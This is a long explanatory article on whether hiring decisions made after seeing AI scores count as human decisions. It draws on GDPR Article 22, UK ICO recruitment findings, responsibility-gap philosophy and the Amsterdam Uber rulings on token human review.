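# Should AI-assisted decisions count as human decisions? The "AI-informed human" model of accountability

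## What an AI-informed human decision is

An AI-informed human decision is one that a person makes and answers for after seeing an AI system's output. For example, a recruiter might choose whom to interview after seeing a score for each applicant, or a loan officer might approve or refuse a loan after seeing the predicted risk of default. Many laws and employers prefer this arrangement to full automation for consequential decisions, which determine whether, or on what terms, a person gets a job, loan, home, school place, treatment or benefit. The organisation keeps much of the machine's speed, and the people it turns down can still ask someone why. It is hard to say whether the result should count as a human decision, because the person's part can range from reading the file closely to just clicking "approve".

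### Three arrangements

A person may decide a case without seeing any AI output, or after seeing some. A decision that takes effect without any person weighing the case is a solely automated decision.

People outside the field tend to overlook AI-informed human decisions. Revealing Reality (2025), a research agency, studied public attitudes for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. It found that participants often saw only two possibilities, a human decision or a fully automated one. All of them reacted strongly against full automation in recruitment, yet some saw benefits in light automated filtering at an early stage. Those views are hard to reconcile, since an early filter ends the process for anyone it removes.

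*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the person alone, the AI alone and the AI-informed person as separate options, any of which can produce the best decisions. The AI-informed person is therefore not simply a halfway point between human and machine. Which option is best depends largely on how much the AI's information overlaps with the person's. When there is little overlap, even a fallible person gains from the advice, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. But when the overlap is heavy, a person who mistakes the AI's agreement for new evidence decides so badly that the AI-informed option is never the best.

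"AI-informed human" is a descriptive name, and engineers have a more established term for much the same idea, "augmented intelligence." IEEE's explainer *Augmented Intelligence* reserves the term for systems in which a human makes the final decision, and traces the idea to William Ross Ashby's work in cybernetics. Both names mean that the system produces an output and a person then decides, but neither specifies how much the output influenced the person. Legislators define a human decision in different ways, some by what the person did and others by what effect the output had.

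### An example: 500 applicants for one job

An employer advertises one job and receives 500 applications. An AI system scores all of them, shows the recruiter the top 40, and recommends interviewing 20 of them. The recruiter spends three minutes on each of the 40 files, two hours in all. A manager then interviews 20 people and hires one.

| Stage | People considered | People rejected | Who read the rejected people's files |
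|---|---|---|---|
| AI scoring | 500 | 460 | Nobody |
| Recruiter's reading | 40 | 20 | The recruiter, for three minutes each |
| Manager's interviews | 20 | 19 | The recruiter; the manager also met them |

The saving is considerable. At the same pace, the recruiter would have needed 25 hours to read all 500 files.

The hire is a person's decision, because a manager met the candidate, compared her with 19 others and chose her. But 460 people, 92% of the applicants, lost their chance of the job without anyone reading their files. It is less clear whether a person decided against the 20 applicants whom the recruiter set aside. The recruiter had each file open, with the AI's recommendation beside it. If the 20 who went forward are exactly the 20 the AI recommended, the numbers don't show whether the recruiter thought about each case and agreed or was rubber-stamping, which means approving AI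 outputs without weighing the case.

Somebody at the employer, or at the vendor (the company that builds or runs the AI system), presumably set the cut-off at 40. That was a choice about how the process would work rather than a decision about the 460, because whoever made it had no view of any particular applicant and did not know who would fall below the cut-off.

The ICO's *Key findings*, part of a 2026 report on automated recruitment, helps to separate rules from decisions. Some employers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and automatically remove those they could not employ. The ICO does not regard that outcome as a decision, because the system enforces a static rule and does not evaluate the candidate. A score, however, comes from an analysis of the applicant's answers or history, so a rejection based on a low score looks like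 a decision about that applicant, no matter who set the cut-off.

### One process, many decisions

Whether a human decided can therefore vary within a single hiring process. The ICO looks for meaningful human involvement in each decision, about each candidate and at each stage, and it saw the most difficulty where employers were rejecting people.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another part of the same report, describes a manager who has every candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score for each. Although trained to review all the scores, the manager concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated decisions, even though a person had access to every file and formally made each rejection. The 460 applicants in the example received even less human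 review than the red candidates.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how that right applies when a process has several stages. Human input may be adequate in general but missing for some people, such as the 460. It may be unclear which step is "the decision". An early automated step can also rule out an outcome, however carefully humans review the case later. The manager may interview with great care, but cannot hire the person ranked 41st. Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find clear, fair and consistent interpretations for many realistic cases. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, thought the law's focus on the final step was perhaps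 the most significant of these problems, because earlier automated steps shape the choices that reach the last person in the chain.

Where an employer places the tool can matter more than which tool it buys. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed a real recruitment system before a municipality integrated it. The system interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and produces a ranked list. The researchers modelled three ways of fitting it into the municipality's existing process for senior posts:

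- In the lightest version the system only takes in applications and checks hard requirements. Recruiters and the hiring manager still score everyone who passes, and then meet to draw up a shortlist.
- In an intermediate version the AI ranking replaces their own scoring. Every candidate who passes the hard requirements still reaches the meeting, but the people in the room have formed no independent opinion beforehand, and departing from the ranking takes more work than accepting it.
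- In the fullest version the meeting disappears. Candidates above a threshold go on to tests and interviews, and the rest leave the process "unseen by any human assessor".

All three versions use the same software, so auditing the scoring model alone could not show which version was in use, even though a person would consider a low-ranked candidate in one version and not in another. The 500-applicant example combines features of two versions. The 460 applicants are in the same position as candidates below the threshold in the fullest version, while the recruiter's work on the other 40 resembles the meeting that starts from an AI ranking.

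### Who gives reasons, who pays and who puts it right

A person can be accountable for a decision in several senses. Answerability means having to give reasons for the decision when others ask. Liability means having to pay, repair the harm or face punishment if the decision was unlawful. Accountability can also include a duty to find out what went wrong and correct it, both for the applicant who complained and for future applicants.

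These duties can fall on different people. Suppose a fault in the scoring marks down anyone with a gap in their work history, and one of the 460 complains. The applicant is most likely to reach the recruiter, who never saw the file and has no reasons to give. The employer may have to pay. The vendor may be the only one able to fix the scoring, and may never have dealt with the applicant. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says that US courts are letting claims against vendors go forward but that this "doesn't take the employer off the hook". A manager who can explain all 19 rejections after interview may never have to pay anything personally if one of them proves unlawful.

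Responsibility can also exist in name only. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for an AI-shaped decision or evaluation that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. In one of its cases, a peer reviewer submits model-generated objections and remains formally responsible for them, but cannot explain or defend them. Ye proposes that institutions identify which judgments need a human owner, without requiring a full log of every prompt. The owner must be able to explain the reasoning, agree with the result, respond to anyone who contests it and make sure mistakes are corrected. This position paper relies on two illustrative cases and does not measure how common unowned judgments are, but its list of duties transfers easily to hiring. Given enough attention, the recruiter could meet all of them for the 40 files, but the employer would have to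 name someone else for the other 460.

Organizations commonly divide these duties among several people, with or without AI. In the municipality that Brännström and colleagues studied, recruiters assess candidates and make a recommendation, the hiring manager takes formal responsibility for the choice, the HR manager must ensure that others can reconstruct the process, and whoever hears an appeal must work out the basis for the decision. Before any AI was introduced, the staff gave their first scores without structured documentation and kept no formal record of why they had shortlisted one person over another, so a process run entirely by people can also leave a rejected candidate without an answer. Communications of the ACM's *Boolean Clashes*, an opinion article on recruiting, connects this division of duties to the "many hands" problem, in which it becomes very hard to identify who is responsible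 for a harm because sourcing specialists, recruiters, hiring managers, administrators and several AI systems all contribute to the outcome. The article recommends examining the whole working process, since bias can enter at any point.

### What the tools produce, and how widely employers use them

Most current tools produce a score, a ranking, a summary or a recommendation. Selection Lab, a vendor, lists psychometric and skills scores, ranked shortlists, interview summaries, "best fit" suggestions to the hiring manager, and pass/fail triage, in which the system rejects or advances people at a threshold. It classifies a ranking as decision support if a recruiter reviews it and as automated decision-making if it removes candidates by itself. The ICO found employers using tools to score CVs, written answers, interview transcripts and behaviour games, and in some cases to predict personality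 from a candidate's language and tone on video. Recruiters can also be misled about where a score came from. In the system that Brännström and colleagues examined, human evaluators on the vendor's side score a minority of candidates, and the results don't show the recruiter which ones.

Estimates of how many employers use such tools depend on whom a survey reaches and what it counts as use. In the UK, a government survey found that the share of businesses using AI for any purpose rose from 16% to 32% in a year, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. The share using it to hire can only be lower. In the United States, the human resources association SHRM surveyed HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 39% of organisations used AI in HR and 27% used it in recruiting. Among employers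 with at least 5,000 staff, 60% used AI in HR, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. Hale (2026) reported a similar reluctance in September in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment*.

Surveys of hiring managers give much higher figures. Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members in mid-2026 and found that 87% used AI in at least one part of recruitment, most often for screening. Recruitment here is defined broadly and includes writing job descriptions and scheduling interviews. Growth in AI use during 2026 may explain some of the gap with SHRM's figure, but more of it probably arises because Resume Genius asked individuals about any use, while SHRM asked about adoption by the organisation.

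The surveys conflict on how many employers let AI reject candidates without human review. In MyPerfectResume's 2026 survey, *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, 65% of US employers reported that AI automatically rejects candidates before any human review. Resume Genius, another résumé company, had earlier surveyed about 1,000 hiring managers and found only 6% whose AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. A separate 19% said that AI screens out some candidates under rules set by humans. Together those answers cover at most a quarter of respondents. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* summarises the Resume Genius survey.

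Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of an AI rejection. In a SHRM article on hiring transparency, Mike Bradshaw of the software provider Pinpoint says that many automated rejections are emails triggered by basic criteria such as location or experience, and that AI making independent, nuanced hiring decisions is the exception. One manager may count an email triggered by such criteria as an AI rejection, while another may see it as applying a human rule.

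Employers may also misjudge their own processes. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. Many had not considered that they were doing so. These employers volunteered, so the finding can't be used to estimate a national rate, but it is a reason to distrust survey answers that report human review.

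The employer with 500 applicants would be unusual by MyPerfectResume's count, since only 3% of employers said AI rejects more than 75% of applicants. It is easier to imagine AI rejecting such a large share in mass recruitment, one of the main settings where the ICO found these tools. The ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. One recruiter spending three minutes on each application would need 500 hours to read them all.

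## Whether to require a human decision-maker

Reading all 500 applications would take the employer's recruiter 25 hours. Whether a law or company policy should require this depends on what a human decision is supposed to achieve, and the history of the existing laws gives little guidance. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) traces the right to a 1978 French statute that barred courts and public authorities from judging people's conduct based on an automated personality profile. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive contained a forerunner of the GDPR's Article 22, but Huq found little evidence of why legislators included it. In the United States, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held in 2016 that an algorithmic risk score could not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender could live safely under supervision in the community.

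Such a requirement also has to specify when the person acts. People shape every machine decision in advance by choosing the training data and the outcome for the system to predict, so a rule that accepted any human involvement would exclude almost nothing. Huq concludes that the right can only mean human judgment after the system has classified a particular person. In the hiring example, reading a rejected applicant's file would satisfy it, but choosing to cut the list at 40 would not.

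Legal scholars disagree about whether anything justifies a right to a human decision. Shany (2023) treats it as a candidate for a new human right and examines its supporters' justifications, including their moral claims and their analysis of the problem. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity. Supporters mostly argue that a person catches errors, notices exceptional cases, can answer for the result, and shows the applicant respect.

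### Catching the AI's mistakes

The argument from accuracy is that a person should check each decision before it takes effect, because an AI system makes some mistakes that a person would catch, and nobody should lose a job, a home or a benefit through a mistake that someone could easily have caught. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that makes the argument look compelling. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one person looked into the result.

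However, reviewers also add mistakes of their own. Suppose the recruiter catches half of the AI's wrong recommendations on the 40 files, but also changes a tenth of the right ones. The effect of the review then depends on how good the AI was to begin with. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

| AI's wrong recommendations, out of 40 | Wrong ones the recruiter corrects | Right ones the recruiter changes | Wrong decisions after review |
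|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The same recruiter would reduce errors when reviewing a poor system but add them when reviewing a good one. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer changes, then review reduces errors only when *ce* is greater than *f*(1 − *e*). With the recruiter's figures, the AI must be wrong more than one time in six for review to help. The more accurate the AI is, the more selective a reviewer has to be to reduce errors.

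Huq cites evidence from criminal justice that reviewers often fail this test. When probation officers overrode a statistical assessment of the risk of reoffending, overall accuracy fell, and a study of overrides by US federal probation officers found a similar result. Insisting on human judgment can also do practical damage. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to look had a far lower success rate.

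Human decisions also vary with the person who makes them. US federal judges once had to follow sentencing guidelines, which worked as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's prison sentence. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Huq uses this history to warn against adding human discretion to an algorithm, though he accepts that a disparity alone does not prove a system flawed, because whether it is flawed depends on what punishment is for. A field experiment published in 2004 found bias in hiring too. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more calls from employers than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

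Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the inference that because human decisions are flawed, machines would make better ones. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms can't handle, and that automation changes the nature of a decision by favouring what is quantifiable. This objection is strong in hiring because it is hard to establish that a system is more accurate than a person. The employer learns how the one person it hired performs, but not how the other 499 applicants would have performed. Even Huq would abandon machine evaluation of employees where no good measure of job performance exists, and he would keep machines away from decisions that require ethical judgment.

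If the AI is more accurate and the recruiter sees only the file the AI sees, accuracy is not a general reason to require a human. It could still be a reason where the recruiter knows something the AI does not, as in the Bayesian framework described earlier. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, but they expect the argument from AI errors to "wear thin as technology evolves". A requirement meant to last would therefore need a justification that holds even when the AI is usually right.

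### Noticing the case that nobody foresaw

One argument for having a person read the file is that a score can reflect only the information the system's designers gave it. Some applicants' prospects depend on other facts, which a person might notice and a fair process should be able to consider. For example, an applicant may have spent her two-year gap in employment running a relative's business without pay. A system that treats all gaps alike may be right about most applicants and still wrong about her, so better average accuracy does not defeat this argument, though it does defeat the argument from accuracy.

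Huq replies that unforeseen facts often don't affect the result, because many legal rules depend on a closed list of facts. A driver's good reason for hurrying, for example, doesn't change a numerical speed limit. His point works well for eligibility rules, such as the right to work in the UK, but less well for choosing whom to interview, where the employer usually applies an open standard, such as who would do the job best. Huq expects that even open standards will develop into predictable sub-rules after thousands of similar decisions, but an employer filling one unusual post may never make that many.

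Huq has a better reply for flaws that affect many people. If the scoring mishandles employment gaps, the right response is to repair it, which helps everyone with a gap. Reading one file helps only that applicant and may delay the repair. But someone has to discover the flaw first, and Huq allows that individual reviews can help diagnose it. Some facts will also be so rare that no sensible amount of training data would cover them.

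A narrower rule might offer a human decision only to people the AI turned down, or only to those who just missed the threshold. Huq doubts that even this would reduce errors. Some people who ask for a review will have a genuine mistake to correct, but others will be trying to overturn a correct decision, and a reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart. Wealth, education or social class may be a better predictor of who asks than the merits of the case. In hiring, a wrongly successful appeal also takes an opportunity from someone else, because the manager has only 20 interview slots. Huq reasons from incentives and does not measure who appeals or how often they deserve to win.

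A threshold also fits this argument poorly. Reading the files of the applicants ranked 41st to 60th, who just missed the recruiter's list, would take only an hour, but an applicant whose score is badly wrong may be ranked 400th. An employer would be more likely to find her by giving applicants a box to explain anything unusual and assigning a person to read the answers.

### Having someone to give reasons and take the blame

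The argument from answerability doesn't depend on the person making better decisions. It can be set out as follows:

1. Someone who loses an important opportunity through another's decision is entitled to have somebody give reasons for it and, if it was wrong, accept the blame.
2. A person can fairly be blamed only for something over which that person had control.
3. When an AI system decides alone, nobody has enough control over the result.
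4. Therefore a person should make the decision.

The claims about control come from a debate over the "responsibility gap". Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, first describes how responsibility is divided for ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in the manual how a machine will behave, and the operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This division doesn't work for a machine that learns while in use. Matthias imagines an office lift that adjusts to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator did not choose that behaviour and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, so both can fairly deny responsibility and nobody else is responsible.

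Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, Sparrow argues, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Requiring a human to check each decision can remove the reason for using the AI. Matthias makes this point in a footnote about a system that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but hospitals would use the system precisely where they had no expert, and with an expert beside every machine "nobody would need the machine in the first place". Human review is a little more feasible in the hiring example, because the employer does have a recruiter. But if the recruiter reads all 500 files carefully, the AI saves no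 reading time, although its scores may still improve the choices.

Other philosophers deny that the gap exists, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies, so they need not create a gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that those who worry about gaps need to specify when one arises, which is less clear than they suppose, and to explain why it would be bad. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, rejects the second challenge, arguing that saying responsibility is missing already implies that someone ought to have it, so a gap that nobody needs to worry about makes no sense.

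Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps. Some choices force people to sacrifice one important value for another, and making them is a heavy burden. Handing these choices to a machine could relieve that burden, provided that others accept that nobody is to blame. A recruiter choosing between two equally deserving candidates might appreciate the relief, but the rejected candidate has less reason to, especially if it could also let the employer avoid explaining a careless process.

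When Matthias's argument is applied to hiring, its weakest step is the claim that nobody has control. The employer decided to use the system, could have tested it, chose the cut-off and can stop using it at any time. The employer could not predict which 460 people would fall below the cut-off, but a school that sets a pass mark can't predict who will fail either, and it is still responsible for the exam. The argument is also strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. An employer whose vendor fixes the scoring before applications arrive has more control than the owner of the lift.

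That answer works better for assigning blame than for explaining decisions. The employer can explain why it uses the system and what the system looks for, but it may have nobody who can explain why the applicant ranked 312th received her score. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept is defective and replaces it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Problems of knowledge and control are separate in the hiring example, because the employer controls whether to use the score, while the vendor may be the only one with a chance of explaining it.

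Requiring a person to decide every case also does not guarantee reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool analyses the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and either signs it or revises it. If the referee revises it, the agency investigates the discrepancy. A named official would approve every ruling, but a referee who spends five minutes on a case may be able to do little more than repeat the tool's analysis. The plan also gives referees a reason to agree with the tool, since only disagreement leads to an investigation.

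### Whether an algorithm is easier to question than a person

The demand for reasons can even favour using an algorithm. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) accepts that algorithms can be opaque but argues that they make discrimination easier to prove. Someone who suspects a recruiter of discriminating has to infer the recruiter's motives from ambiguous behaviour. The recruiter may hide those motives or be unaware of them, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable, as a later section explains. An investigator can examine the outcome an algorithm's designers chose to predict, the inputs they gave it and the data they trained it on.

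An investigator can also run the system again. To test whether the scoring penalises employment gaps, they could remove the gap from each affected application among the 460, score those applications again and count how many would have reached the top 40. No equivalent test exists for the recruiter, who can't reread a file as if for the first time. Huq argues that designers settle many of an algorithm's reasons before anyone uses it, when they decide what it should aim for, and that once those choices are in code, it is harder to invent a better justification afterwards. Judges and officials, by contrast, often give no reasons for their decisions. The US Supreme Court, for instance, usually gives none when it declines to hear an appeal.

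Kleinberg and colleagues do not expect these benefits to "happen automatically", so someone has to require the employer or the vendor to keep the version of the system that scored the applicants, along with the applications and the scores, and to let an investigator use them. Rerunning the software would still mislead an investigator if people had produced some of the scores, as in the system that Brännström and colleagues studied. An audit can show that the scoring treats people with employment gaps differently without settling whether the employer was entitled to do so, and somebody still has to defend that choice.

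Easier auditing is a better reason to keep the algorithm's records than to remove the person. In an AI-informed process, the investigator can rerun the scoring and compare the recruiter's overrides across groups of applicants. If the recruiter mostly overrides in favour of men, the stored scores provide a baseline that an entirely human process would lack. However, the investigator cannot reproduce the final decision, so an employer that cares most about proving it did not discriminate may prefer full automation.

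### Being judged by someone who could change places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson give a reason for human judgment that would hold however capable machines became. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. Jurors can imagine themselves as the defendant, and that awareness should affect how they judge. By this reasoning, an AI system should not be a juror or a judge until it can also be a defendant. In a 2023 follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that exchanging places makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle.

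The argument's main example is the criminal jury, where citizens exercise the state's power over each other. A private employer is not a democracy, so applying the argument to hiring requires the further premise that anyone with power over another person's livelihood owes them this kind of recognition. Recruiters can offer it because they apply for jobs too and know what it is like to wait for an answer. Someone who accepts the premise will want a recruiter to make the decision, even if the AI would choose better employees.

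Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies most directly in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, arguing that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it helps to secure. Those ends may require role-reversibility when people judge each other, but an AI judge might achieve them in another way. For example, a system that applied the same criteria to everyone could remove the fear that those in power will exempt themselves from harsh treatment. The reply fails for anyone who values the relationship between judge and judged for its own sake, and better technology would not resolve that disagreement because it is about values.

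Huq questions whether human decisions are more respectful. It can be humiliating for people to appear before a stranger who hears about their failings, may dislike them and ranks them in minutes. A machine might spare them that because it has no feelings about them. He points to Woebot, an automated therapist that some users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Huq also observes that people may hope for mercy but cannot claim it, which makes it a weak basis for a right.

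Many people nonetheless object to a process without a human, as the participants in the ICO's research did. Huq suspects that this preference may fade as people get used to machines, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may one day demand AI decisions from government instead. But an employer recruiting today has to deal with the preferences applicants have now. If good candidates withdraw because they resent the process, their resentment is a practical reason to involve a human, whether or not it supports a right to one.

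A related complaint is that a score treats applicants as members of a group and not as individuals. Huq answers with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past, looks at it and concludes the same. If they are wrong, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have poor eyesight. Evidence like the friend's, which depends on what happened, matters for punishing past conduct, because a penalty that ignores what people did can't deter them from doing it. Choosing whom to interview is mostly prediction, and evidence like the owner's is often good enough for that. Recruiters also generalise, and an AI system can use details about an individual if the employer supplies them.

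### A person in every case, or an organisation that answers

A good argument for human involvement may not require a person to weigh every case. The employer itself can be liable, publish its criteria, fix the scoring and apologise. To give an individual applicant reasons, it needs a person who can study her case, but that person could do so after she asks. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for the systems as a whole. If 20 of the 460 applicants contested their rejections and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend ten hours on reviews. Spending three minutes on each of the 460 files would take 23 hours, and the applicants who contested would get a tenth of the attention.

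That arrangement satisfies much of the demand for answerability, though it relies on applicants knowing they can ask. Having one person approve all 500 decisions could satisfy less of it. A recruiter without the time or authority to disagree would add a name to each decision but few reasons, and might get the blame for a fault in the scoring. People who believe nobody should lose an opportunity until someone is ready to justify the loss will still want a person involved beforehand. In their view, explaining a rejection a month later can't make up for nobody having been ready to defend it at the time.

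An employer can also allow for discretion without having a person read every file, but it needs a way for unusual cases to reach a person, and it needs to check samples of the rest for problems that applicants do not report. Huq would concentrate on such checks of the system as a whole, and would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the normal standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, although he leaves the details to later work. His article deals with decisions by the state, so applying his proposal to a private employer requires further argument, particularly if no court or regulator can inspect the employer's system.

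Respect is the hardest of these aims to delegate to an organisation. A company can't apply for a job or imagine being turned down, and a person who reads only the contested cases imagines being in the position of only the applicants who complained. If role-reversibility matters for its own sake, it matters as much for the person ranked 500th as for the one ranked 41st. An employer that accepts this argument would have to set aside the 25 hours however accurate the AI became, and probably many more, because three minutes is very little time to imagine being someone else.

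## Testing whether a human took a real part

Any law that treats human and automated decisions differently needs a way to tell them apart. One way is a human-involvement test, under which a decision counts as human if a person did enough in making it. The EU, the UK and California all apply such tests to hiring. The three differ on how much involvement is enough and on what an employer must do when there was too little.

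### The word "solely" in the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using software to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well she would do a job. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) breaks the article into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Hiring can meet the last condition, because the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example.

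The Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, wrote in its 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still "solely" automated. A literal reading of "solely" would exclude any decision that a person touched, so an employer could escape the article by having someone click "approve" on a list of 460 rejections. The group's successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018. They do not bind the courts, and they set no minimum time per case or number of overrides.

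Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises a warning sign suggested by the ICO that year. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. Reviewers must also be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system would also agree with it most of the time, but it is a reason to look for other evidence of what the reviewer did.

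Article 22 still allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Working Party thought the contract exception might cover an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically draw up a shortlist without first using software to remove the unsuitable ones. The employer with 500 applications would find it hard to argue that it needs the software, because its recruiter could read them all in 25 hours.

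The EU had not changed Article 22 by October 2026, when Rijo still described the original version as the law. The European Commission proposed an amendment in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would have helped the employer with 500 applications. The campaign network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed a draft compromise among national governments that appeared to drop the change, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May on the package's separate AI part, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), but that part did not include the proposal to amend the GDPR.

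### What Uber's reviewers did

The best-known rulings on token human review come from Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola for information about the algorithms that managed them. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the logic behind a solely automated decision, so the companies had a reason to argue that humans had made the decisions.

In one of the cases, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious activity, and a specialised team then investigated the facts of each case, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human involvement, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports.

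The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, says that Uber described manual investigations by a risk team in Kraków but did not show that they were "much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also could not point to any examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, which Turner (2023) describes as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop".

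The two courts heard much the same description of the review, but the appeal court wanted evidence that it had happened as described. On paper, Uber's procedure was stricter than the one in the hiring example, where a single recruiter spends three minutes on each file, so an employer that can produce only a written procedure is in a weak position. The ruling does not require every reviewer to speak to the person concerned. A driver accused of fraud may have an innocent explanation that is not in the data, whereas job applicants have already made their case in their applications.

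BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court upheld three of the four drivers' claims to information about the decisions, but found too little to show that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth. Uber then failed to comply fully, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, drivers in the case against Ola asked about their "fraud probability score", their "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. Across the three cases, the court classed several such processes as automated decisions, including the calculation of fraud scores. A score could therefore itself be a decision, even if a person later acted on it. The EU's highest court took a similar view of credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment in December 2023. Metikoš (2023)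 observes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three rulings, that the court granted most of the drivers' requests.

Uber's dispute with the Dutch data protection authority concerns decisions in which, according to the regulator, no human took part. In August 2026 the authority fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention".

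Uber disputes this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, there is no final judgment yet.

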